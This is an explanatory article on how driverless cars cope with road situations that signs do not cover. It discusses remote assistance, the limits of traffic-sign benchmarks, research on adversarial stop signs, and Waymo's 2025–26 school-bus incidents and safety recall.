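# Can driverless cars handle road situations that traffic signs do not cover?

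## What a driverless car relies on, and what counts as an unstructured situation

A driverless car is a road vehicle driven by an automated driving system (ADS). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that supplies most of the field's vocabulary, defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Signs, traffic lights and painted lines guide much of that task. An ADS may read them all correctly and still lack what it needs to choose its next move, for example, when a road worker has put cones across the lane or a police officer is waving traffic through a red light. Reading signs well is weak evidence that an ADS can handle such situations, because signs are uniform, easy to see and often already on the car's map.

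Most of the public evidence about such moments concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, which files public reports on its incidents and runs a large fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the fleet at about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, driving over four million miles a week. Companies with fewer driverless cars generate fewer reports, so the number of reports about Waymo does not show whether it drives better or worse than its rivals.

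### Levels 4 and 5

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to the roles of the human and the machine. Up to Level 2, a human drives or supervises. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system does all the driving and brings the car to safety when something goes wrong, so nobody needs to be ready to take over. It drives only within its operational design domain (ODD), the places, roads, speeds and weather in which its maker designed it to drive. One example of an ODD in the standard is a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A Level 5 system has no such limit and can drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled human could reasonably drive.

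The term "fully automated" covers both Level 4 and Level 5. Every robotaxi now on the road is at most Level 4, and no system can yet drive everywhere.

A car's automation level describes what its maker intended, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish it. A passenger can therefore learn from the label "Level 4" who is responsible for the driving, but very little about how the car copes with a row of cones. Under the SAE standard, even a Level 5 car may pull over and wait when it meets a flooded road, a white-out snowstorm or glare ice, so handling a situation sometimes means not driving through it.

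Only a very narrow ODD keeps out unexpected situations. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, but on fixed courses behind physical barriers that city streets lack. SAE International gives unannounced roadworks within the vehicle's ODD as an example of when a Level 4 vehicle cannot proceed alone.

### One junction, step by step

As a driverless car prepares to turn left at a junction with traffic lights, its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) scan the scene many times a second. The car also carries a stored map, which typically records the lanes, the stop line, the speed limit and the position of each traffic light. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels data on rare driving events, told Tech Brew in early 2026 that automated driving systems tend to rely on sensors and detailed maps, and that anything that confounds them is a problem.

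Perception turns the sensor data into a description of the scene, such as a van approaching at 30 mph, a pedestrian at the kerb and a green light for the turning lane. Prediction forecasts what other road users will do over the next few seconds, for example that the van will probably keep going and that the pedestrian may step out. Planning then chooses the car's path and speed to fit those forecasts. In this case, the car creeps forward, lets the van pass and completes the turn. The system repeats these steps continuously, so if the pedestrian does step out, it changes the plan within a fraction of a second.

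Now suppose a water main has burst in the side road. A worker has set cones across the turning lane and left a gap that leads over the centre line. The light is still green, and the map still shows the lane as open. The signs at the junction are all still legible, but none covers this situation, so the system has to infer from the cones what the worker wants drivers to do.

When a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, it can seek a minimal risk condition, a safe state that is usually a stop. According to SAE International, this may mean stopping in the current lane or making a longer manoeuvre to get out of traffic. Stopping in the lane can hold up the vehicles behind.

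### Asking a human

Before abandoning a trip, a driverless car can usually request remote assistance, which is advice from a distant human while the car still does the driving. The standard separately classifies a distant human who steers and brakes in real time as a remote driver. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes remote assistance as mostly questions and answers. For example, a car that meets an odd arrangement of cones may ask which lane they are meant to close. To answer, the human agent can view live feeds from the exterior cameras, rewind the footage, and see a 3D picture of what the car has detected. In harder cases, the agent proposes a path, such as one through a private driveway that the car would normally avoid. The ADS compares the advice with its sensor data and may still stop.

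Other companies say they divide the work in much the same way. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked several of them how their remote staff work. The driverless-truck company Aurora replied that its specialists cannot drive a truck remotely, and that a truck whose request goes unanswered will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility also ruled out remote driving in its letter to Markey, and said the ADS can reject, adjust or delay an assistant's suggestions.

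Remote assistance has obvious limits. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any given time in February 2026, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles, and they respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. The company puts the median one-way delay of the connection at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, but this covers only the signal's travel time, and a person still has to look at the scene and understand it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) points to the gap these limits leave when a car, or the public around it, needs urgent intervention.

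A harder question is who deserves the credit when the advice works. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. By the definitions, the ADS performed the whole driving task, but a person supplied the one piece of understanding the scene required. Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, goes further and argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that some remote assistants are in effect filling a driving role. Waymo has described its agents' information as just one additional input to the system, and Koopman answers that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a computer.

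An outsider who watches a driverless car get through roadworks cannot tell whether software or a person worked out the route. The companies could settle this by publishing how often their cars request human help. Waymo wrote in 2024 that its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations unaided, but it gave no number. When Markey asked for the frequency, Interiano answered that it varies, and May Mobility replied that such numbers are not comparable between companies and could mislead.

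### One network instead of several parts

The car in the junction example above has a modular design, in which perception, prediction and planning are separate parts that pass a readable description of the scene between them. Some developers instead train a single neural network to turn sensor data directly into a path, which is called an end-to-end design.

In a modular system, perception passes on only the details that fit its categories. At the burst water main, it may report five cones and a pedestrian to the planning module, but not that the pedestrian wears a hard hat and is pointing at the gap. A single network can, in principle, use any detail in the image. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that this approach lets cars navigate scenes they have never encountered, but that is an expectation that needs testing. When a car with a single network makes a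 mistake, engineers have no intermediate description to check, so it is harder to find out whether the network failed to detect the worker or misinterpreted his gesture.

Many real systems fall somewhere between. In an August blog post about its own product, Waymo (2026) describes a system with two parts. A fast part combines the sensor data for real-time control, and a slower vision-language model, which takes in images and text, reasons about complex and rare scenes. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) treated an earlier description of the same split as an attempt to win trust after deadly incidents involving pets.

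### When a situation is unstructured

A structured cue is a standardised signal with a fixed meaning, such as a sign, a traffic light or a lane line. An unstructured situation is one in which structured cues are missing, contradictory or insufficient to settle what to do. For example, cues are missing at a junction where the power has failed, contradictory where cones lead traffic across a solid line, and insufficient where the light is green but the road is full of geese.

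Strangeness alone does not make a situation unstructured. Ed Olson, the chief executive of May Mobility, gives the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. If the reflections do not confuse the sensors and the person stays on the pavement, the car should drive on. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of difficult driving scenes, applies the same idea in selecting its clips. An AI model scored each clip from 1 to 10. An unusual sight that changes nothing for the car earns a 3 or a 4, and a clip scores higher only if the car has to respond, for example by braking. This test is sensible because it ties difficulty to what the car must do.

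Research on rare driving situations distinguishes four kinds of rarity, which Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, set out as follows, here with an everyday case of each:

- rare objects, such as a mattress that has fallen off a van;
- rare layouts, such as a temporary lane closure that the map does not show;
- rare behaviours, such as a driver coming the wrong way down the street;
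- rare environmental conditions, such as fog or the glare of a low sun.

Unstructured situations often occur together. A single work zone can contain barrels, a closed lane and a worker with a stop paddle, which is why Ghosh and colleagues built their benchmark from work zones.

All this is commonly called the long tail, meaning the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common enough to matter. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), a paper on rare failures of perception, describes a small number of very common events and a large number of rare ones. More driving is a slow way to collect examples of the rare events, since each extra hour on the road brings mostly more of the common ones. Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, has said that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful. Olson compares trying to collect every odd case in advance to a game of Pokémon,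 and thinks it fails because the tail is too long. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) also concludes that nobody can anticipate all the rare cases on open roads.

Out-of-distribution, a related but distinct term, describes input unlike a model's training data, however common that input may be in the world. *Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge to Address Long-tail Events* (2024) reports that in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, moments when the car sets off again after a full stop made up 0.28% of the training samples, and three-point turns did not occur in the training data at all. Both manoeuvres are ordinary for human drivers, so this kind of rarity depends on the dataset as well as the road. In the scenes used for *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), 88% of the recordings come from daytime,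 so the researchers count night as part of the long tail.

Unfamiliar situations are not always hard for a driverless car. A lorry in a colour that no training image contained should cause no trouble, for example. Some familiar situations are hard, though. Tech Brew notes that many robotaxi mishaps, including those with school buses, involve things too common to count as edge cases.

### Four places where a failure can arise

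When a car does the wrong thing in an unstructured situation, the fault can lie in any of four places.

1. Not seeing. The system fails to detect something that matters, such as a pedestrian almost hidden behind a parked van.
2. Seeing but misjudging the meaning. It detects every cone and concludes that they close the wrong lane.
3. Judging rightly but choosing the wrong action. It recognises the closed lane and then stops where it blocks an ambulance, or swings out into oncoming traffic.
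4. Failing to get help. The car does not ask, or the answer comes too late, or the answer is wrong.

Better sensors address only the first of these. Olson thinks that general-purpose vision software already handles odd-looking objects fairly well, and that situations that require reasoning about people are harder. He sells such systems, but an experiment also supports his view. Ghosh and colleagues tested planning software in simulated work zones and gave it the position of every object, so it had nothing to detect. The best planner still scored below 60 out of 100, and the planners failed to make the lane changes that the temporary channels required. The experiment does not clearly separate misjudgement from bad choice, because the input did not explicitly mark any lane as closed.

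Real incidents can be just as hard to classify, and some belong in more than one category. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The assistant's answer was wrong, but the car sent the query only because its own software had not determined what the flashing red lights in front of it meant.

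## Traffic-sign recognition as a test of scene understanding

A stopped school bus swings out an arm with a small stop sign on it. Image classifiers have identified such signs almost without error for more than a decade, but a car that recognizes the sign still has to work out whether the arm is fully out, which lanes must stop, and when the last child has crossed. Although sign recognition is easy to measure and looks good in a demonstration, a high score does not prove that a car understands the road.

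1. Traffic signs are regular. They come in a limited number of classes, each with a fixed shape, fixed colours and a fixed symbol. Road authorities place them where drivers will see them, and the car's map often records where they stand.
2. A classifier can exploit that regularity. It can learn to tell a red octagon from a blue disc without learning anything about the junction behind them.
3. Unstructured situations lack that regularity. Nobody standardises how a burst water main looks or how a road worker waves.
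4. A high score on signs therefore does not show that a system grasps the scene around them.

A car that reads traffic signs perfectly may also handle a burst water main very well, but its sign-recognition score is not evidence that it will.

*Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (2020) trained a sign classifier on a single clean drawing of each of 43 German signs, without any photographs. When tested on 12,630 photographs of real signs, the classifier performed about as well as the best earlier methods in related settings, some of which had trained on roughly half of the available photographs. One drawing per sign works this well because signs of the same type look alike across Germany, whereas flooded roads vary too much for a single drawing to represent them.

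If a car has speed limits stored in its map, an observer who sees it slow to 30 mph at the right spot cannot tell whether it read the sign or looked up the limit. The observer could tell only if the sign disagreed with the map. Signs that disagree with the map are mostly temporary ones at roadworks and closures.

### The German benchmark of 2011

Machines overtook people at naming traffic signs in 2011, at least on the photographs used in a public competition, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe in *Man vs. Computer* how they recorded about ten hours of video on German roads in daylight, in March, October and November 2010, and cropped the signs from the frames with only a narrow margin around each. A passing car films the same sign many times, so they kept 30 images from each pass to prevent slow passes from making up too much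 of the set. The set held 51,840 images of more than 1,700 physical signs in 43 classes.

About a quarter of the images formed the test set. The organisers put all the pictures of any one physical sign in the same set. Otherwise a program could have scored well by recognising a particular scratched sign from the training set.

The organisers then tested people on the same pictures. In the first experiment, 32 people each identified 400 signs by clicking one of 43 buttons for each sign. In the second, the organisers tested eight people and had the best one classify all 12,630 test images over several sessions.

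| Who or what named the signs | Correct |
|---|---|
| Committee of neural networks (winning entry) | 99.46% |
| Best single person | 99.22% |
| Average over 32 people | 98.84% |
| Single neural network | 98.31% |
| Random forest (500 decision trees that vote) | 96.14% |
| Linear classifier (the baseline) | 95.68% |

The winning program beat the best person by a small margin, with roughly 68 mistakes against 99. Every other program did worse than the average person. The linear classifier in the bottom row matters more to the question of scene understanding than the winner in the top row. It received a summary of the edge directions in each patch of the picture and drew straight boundaries between the classes. It could not represent a road, a junction or another vehicle, but it still named more than 95% of the signs correctly.

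More than 15% of the winning program's errors came from one physical sign, a yellow diamond that the camera had overexposed until the yellow was mostly gone. More than 70% of the best person's errors were on speed-limit signs, especially at low resolution, where the digits blur. That person made no mistakes on images larger than 45 pixels across, so the program could do better only on smaller ones. On a real road, a sign looks larger as the car approaches, so a driver who cannot read it at first gets a better look a second later. Stallkamp and colleagues also point out that the set-up was unfamiliar to their test subjects and did not reflect real traffic.

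The benchmark also left out much of what a car must do with signs. It contained no night driving. The organisers had already cropped the signs out of the full camera images, so the programs did not have to find them. Nor did the programs have to decide whether a sign applied to the car's lane, or respond to it.

The contest's original recordings contained 70 classes of sign, and the organisers dropped every class with fewer than nine usable passes, which helped bring the number down to 43. That was reasonable, because a competition needs enough examples to train on, but it means that a score of 99.46% describes only the common signs. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), in *Synset Signset Germany*, later generated artificial pictures of 211 German sign classes, including some that were introduced only in 2020 and are still comparatively rare.

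Some newer models are still given the older kind of test. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes LLaVA, a vision-language model that can answer open questions about a picture. The researchers ask it to name a sign's class and match its answer against a list. LLaVA could perhaps explain what a sign requires of the driver, but the test measures only the skill that the linear classifier showed in 2011.

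### Shortcut learning

A classifier can pass a test for the wrong reasons. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on the usual benchmark but fails when conditions change. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use the objects' position and ignore their shape.

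The first test could not have revealed this, because a system could have passed it using any of at least three rules: judge by shape, judge by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. To tell the rules apart, the tester has to change something the intended rule ignores, such as position, and see whether the answers change.

The German benchmark included no such change. Its organisers split the training and test pictures at random from the same drives, so an accidental pattern in one would also turn up in the other. The score alone therefore could not show whether the winning networks took shortcuts. The winning team used only the central part of each picture, which left its networks very little background to exploit.

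In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) examined how much a sign classifier could gain from the background. They built six sets of artificial images, each showing the same 82 German signs. The sets differed only in how much the camera angle varied and whether the background matched the sign. Three sets showed wildlife warnings in the countryside and warnings about children in towns, while the other three had random backgrounds. The researchers then measured how heavily the trained networks relied on pixels outside the sign.

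Sielemann and colleagues found that a network's reliance on the background can reflect the training data and the task, as well as how well the network has learned. This complicates the usual check for shortcuts, which is to draw a heat map of the pixels that influenced the network and worry if it highlights the trees. Deer warnings do stand near forests, and human drivers expect them there. It may be sensible for a network to use trees as a hint, though the hint can mislead it when a deer warning stands next to a supermarket.

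A complete driving system could learn shortcuts from the behaviour of other drivers. If it trained on ordinary traffic, it might learn to stop wherever the car ahead stops. It would then seem to obey stop signs until it reached a junction with no car ahead. More driving data would not necessarily fix this, because the new data would contain the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues point out that large datasets in general still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

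### Missing signs and pictures of signs

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a car would need more than a perfect sign detector, even one that took no shortcuts. Their paper on security criticises researchers who defend image classifiers against tiny, artificial changes to a picture without asking who would attack that way. The stop sign was a favourite example in that research, so Gilmer and colleagues looked at what happens to real stop signs. Some blow over in the wind, and others are missing from junctions that should have them.

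The argument is that no detector finds every sign, so a driverless car must be designed to stay safe when its detector misses one. Even if the detector found every sign, the car would still reach junctions that have none. To handle those safely, it would need to work out from the crossing road, the stop line or the approaching traffic that it should slow down.

A map can compensate for a fallen sign. If an up-to-date map records a stop sign at the junction, the car can stop there even when the sign is down. The map does not help where the authorities never put up a sign, since it would have nothing to record, or with a temporary sign that fell over within hours of going up.

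The opposite problem is a sign that is really there but does not direct traffic. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs, which several shops sell. In a better-known case, captured in a widely circulated video, a Tesla using driver assistance brakes on an open road for a stop sign pictured on a billboard. The case does not show how often driverless cars make this mistake, because it is one driver's video rather than a test, and a Tesla in that mode is a Level 2 car with a human supervising.

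The detector correctly found a stop sign on the billboard, but the car mistakenly treated it as an instruction to stop. A human driver easily dismisses such a picture because the scene around it shows that the sign is too high, the wrong size and not at a junction. A more sensitive sign detector would have made the problem worse, since it would have found the sign on the billboard more reliably.

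### Altered signs and the whole vehicle

Much of the public worry about sign reading concerns deliberate tampering. In 2017, researchers showed that image classifiers misidentified altered stop signs that people could still read. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, doubted that this threatened cars. A classifier names a picture already cropped to the sign, but a car needs a detector, which must find the signs in the whole camera image before naming them. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors on the first group's photographs and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

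Lu and colleagues thought that movement explained much of the difference. As a car approaches, the sign changes in size and angle, and the detector frames it slightly differently each time. An alteration would have to work despite all of those changes. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown this, not that it was impossible.

Two years later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) contradicted that position, reporting altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. However, the result came from only one system and did not establish whether a misread sign leads to a dangerous manoeuvre.

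*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2023) tested whether altered stop signs that defeat a detector also keep a car from stopping. The researchers filmed printed copies of the signs beside a real road and recorded how often each of four detectors still found the sign at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They fed those rates into a simulated car that also tracked objects, planned its path and braked. The alterations made the detectors miss the sign about 45% of the time on average, but the simulated car stopped correctly in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

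The distances explain the result. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from one of the altered signs, the detector still found the sign in about 90% of the frames, and the car's tracking software needed only some of those frames to establish that a stop sign was there. Most of the alteration's successes came further away, where they did no harm. This result is less reassuring in light of what followed. The researchers designed a new alteration with the whole vehicle in mind, and the rate of stop-line violations rose by around 70%, which suggests that the early attacks failed in part because they were designed to fool the detector rather than the whole car.

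A year later, some of the same researchers tested commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the sign readers of four 2023 and 2024 models from leading brands in the United States. The sign readers were driver-assistance functions, and none of the cars was driverless. On the roof of a car park, at 5 mph, all four read ordinary signs correctly every time. The team then tested 30 combinations of car, sign and published alteration, three times each. The alteration never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both involved the stop-sign reader of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the alterations.

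One likely reason is that cars can keep a detected sign in memory. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign when they reached the place where it had stood. An alteration hides a sign from such a car only if it works at every moment when the car could otherwise detect the sign.

The same memory is a weakness when the sign is false. If a car retains whatever it detects, one brief error is enough to make it keep registering a sign that is not there. Wang and colleagues work this out mathematically for deliberate fakes, and the same reasoning applies to accidental ones such as billboards and printed shirts. A design that protects a car against missing a real sign can therefore make it retain a false one for longer, unless another part of the system checks whether a stop sign makes sense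 at that spot.

Sign-level results are a poor guide to how a whole vehicle will behave. A car gets many looks at a sign and may also have a map, so a photograph of a misread stop sign does not show that the car would have driven through the junction, nor does a detector score of 99% show that it would have behaved well. The experiments with altered signs are the best evidence for this, because they measured the detector and the vehicle side by side.

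The whole dispute is also somewhat unrealistic because, as Gilmer and colleagues had already observed, anyone who wants to disable a stop sign can knock it over. No detector can find a sign that is not standing, whether a person or the wind knocked it down.

### Signs that are hard to read

Many traffic signs are hard to interpret, contrary to the assumption so far. A sign may be worn or half hidden behind a branch, or it may give different parking rules for market days. A gantry over a motorway may show five arrows, one of them crossed out, with a line of text that applies only to lorries.

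In *SignReasoner*, Huawei researchers Wang, Lin and Zhao (2026) tested vision-language models on complex signs of this kind, which combine arrows, symbols, numbers and text in more than one language. They found that general models mostly did poorly without special training. The models repeatedly miscounted arrows, mistook one type of arrow for another, or recognised the no-U-turn symbol but assigned it to the wrong lane.

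The task was much harder than the German benchmark behind the 99.46% result of 2011, in which a program picked one of 43 names for each sign. Here a model had to break the whole sign down into its parts and report what each part meant. Some of the models compared, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Special training on only 726 examples markedly improved several models, including one with just 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

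Traffic signs are harder to interpret in combination. "No lorries" is easy, and so is "500 metres ahead", but together they mean that lorries may continue for now and must find another route soon. There are too many possible combinations for any training set to contain them all, so a model has to work out the meaning of a new one from its parts. According to Wang and colleagues, smaller specialised sign readers tend to fail badly on unfamiliar symbols and layouts. Out-of-distribution detection aims to detect signs unlike anything in the training data, which could at least allow the car to respond cautiously.

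The first step of the argument is false for these signs, because they are not regular the way a stop sign is. Success on them is therefore stronger evidence of scene understanding. A model that can tell which of five lanes a prohibition applies to has done some of the reasoning needed to interpret a row of cones. It has done only a little of it, because this test gives the model a picture of the sign alone and never requires it to match the lanes drawn on the sign to the lanes on the road.

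A driverless car cannot obey some signs without understanding the scene around it. In parts of the United States, a school-zone sign sets a lower speed limit "when children are present". Any decent classifier can read those words, but to apply them the car must also detect whether children are nearby and determine whether two teenagers at a bus stop count.

Missing a temporary sign matters even more, because the car's map can't make up for it. When Waymo cars in Phoenix missed signs for closed freeway ramps, reading the signs was part of handling an unstructured situation. So the argument fully holds only for standard, permanent signs that a system identifies from a close-up picture. Most of the well-known scores are for signs of that kind.

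### What a failed sign test would show

A test that proves little when a system passes can still prove a lot when it fails. A rough calculation shows the difference. Take 95% correct on the German benchmark as the pass mark. Suppose that a system that understands road scenes would pass 99 times in 100, and that a system without such understanding would pass 90 times in 100. Both figures are invented, but the second is not absurd, given that the linear classifier passed. By Bayes' rule, the result of the test changes the odds that a system understands scenes as follows:

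odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of this result with understanding ÷ chance of this result without it)

For a pass, the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, which raises 50% confidence that a system is competent to about 52%. For a failure, the ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.10, or 0.1, which lowers the same 50% to about 9%. The exact numbers depend on the guesses, but a failure changes confidence much more than a pass does, as long as nearly all competent systems and most incompetent ones pass.

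Dropping sign tests would be a mistake, because much of ordinary driving depends on structured cues. A car that regularly confused a speed limit of 30 with one of 80 would be dangerous even if it never met an unusual hazard such as a burst water main. A regulator can reasonably reject a system for failing a sign test, but only if the failures form a pattern. A single misread sign, like the overexposed yellow diamond in the German recordings, reflects the camera's performance that day more than the system's ability.

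A tester can learn more from a pass by keeping the sign the same and changing its surroundings, much as Geirhos and colleagues did with their stars and moons. For example, the tester could put one stop sign at a junction and an identical one on the back of a lorry delivering road equipment. A classifier should label both as stop signs, but the car should stop only for the one at the junction.

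## School buses in Austin and Atlanta

When a school bus stops for children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, all 50 states require other traffic to stop, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. In Texas, drivers must then wait until the bus moves again, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, counts the signs and signals on a bus as traffic control devices, like those at the roadside, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

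The stop arm on a school bus is a standard signal that every learner driver knows, but it is harder to obey than a stop sign on a pole. Maps can't record where it will appear, and the car must wait until it folds away. In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove on too soon, and the best-documented reason was unrelated to reading the sign.

### The Atlanta bus

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta, facing the right-hand side of a stopped school bus, where children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then steered slightly right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove down the road along the other side. It passed the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus to keep children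 from walking too close to the bumper, and then the extended stop arm.

ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's explanation that the lights and the stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, and that the car drove slowly and kept a safe distance from the children. The blocked view is a plausible explanation for the start of the manoeuvre, since the stop arm was on the far side of the bus, but it explains less of the end, when the car drove the whole length of that side. A human driver in the side street might not have seen the sign either, but would have seen children getting off a school bus at the kerb, which is enough to infer the need to stop.

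NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The news from Atlanta prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas to search its bus camera footage, which showed Waymo cars repeatedly passing its school buses. None of the bus drivers had reported these incidents, the district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

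### Safety recall 25E084

Waymo traced many of the Austin cases to a change in its software. On 10 December 2025 it filed a safety recall covering 3,067 vehicles with its fifth-generation automated driving system. The filing, published by NHTSA as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains how a car could stop correctly for a school bus and then drive past it.

Waymo had given its cars a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. This is sensible in ordinary traffic, where blocking a bus delays everyone on it. Waymo says the feature began causing this fault only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the automated driving system predicts what other road users intend to do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

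After the change, a car would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing. The ADS sometimes then calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. This was wrong for the bus, because a bus loading children does not need a clear path. The ADS then moved the car, as it usually did when it calculated that the car was blocking a priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

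The car's perception system had worked, because the car was already responding to the bus. The prediction system then wrongly concluded that the car was in the bus's way, and the planning system ranked moving aside above staying put. The ranking was the more serious error, because a car has to wait while a school bus's lights flash even if it really is in the way. A correct ranking would have made the bad prediction harmless.

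Waymo repaired the ADS with new software that no longer puts clearing the way for other vehicles ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. The filing also mentions other improvements around school buses but does not describe them or specify whether the prediction method changed.

The fault is also hard to test for. The feature for priority vehicles was old, and an update to a different part of the software caused the fault. The faulty release would have passed a test that checked only whether the car detected the stop arm and braked. To catch the fault, a tester would have had to keep the car waiting, perhaps with other traffic around it, until the lights went off.

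Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed school buses. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out the repair ahead of the normal schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

The formal safety recall came later, after pressure from the school district and the federal regulator. On 20 November, Austin ISD demanded in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, Topka, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had suspended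 service during those hours, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned to file a safety recall for the fix. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to file the recall.

By then every affected car had the new software, and since Waymo owned them all, there were no other owners to notify. The filing still put on public record what the defect was and when Waymo considered it repaired, so NHTSA could compare later incidents with that date.

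### The wrong answer from remote assistance

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the repair, a Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus because it received a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate, has reconstructed the event from video.

At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms. The street has no central divider, and the Waymo car was approaching from the other direction with no one inside. NTSB notes that it was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed in the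 eastbound lane next to the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the arms still out, and a car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

This failure differed from the one in the safety recall. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car moved off to clear the way for the bus. Changing how the ADS ranks two duties does not help if the ADS acts on an agent's statement that one of them does not apply.

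Although the rule is standard, the buses' lights may cause some of the difficulty. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo said in January it had met with the district and collected data on various light patterns and conditions. The company would probably not need such data if its cars already recognised every active signal.

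It would be premature to blame the agent. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not cover what the agent could see, how long the answer took or why it was wrong. One agent answered one yes-or-no question, and the account shows no sign of the kind of overload that remote assistance faced in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

Whatever the agent saw, a single "No" seems too weak a reason for the car to move, because passing a bus whose signals are on may mean hitting a child, while waiting for one whose signals are off only delays some traffic. The car can't wait indefinitely, since school buses also park with their signals off, sometimes for hours, and it would block the street. But boarding is usually quick, so a car in doubt could wait as long as an ordinary stop takes before asking anyone, or ask for a second answer before moving.

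In an information request sent on 3 December, nearly six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had already told Waymo to explain what role remote assistance played around school buses and what criteria the ADS or an agent used to decide that a car could proceed despite a stopped bus.

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The investigation covers the Austin incidents together, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. The board later added a 25 March incident in which a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in early 2027 at the soonest.

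### Why the counts differ

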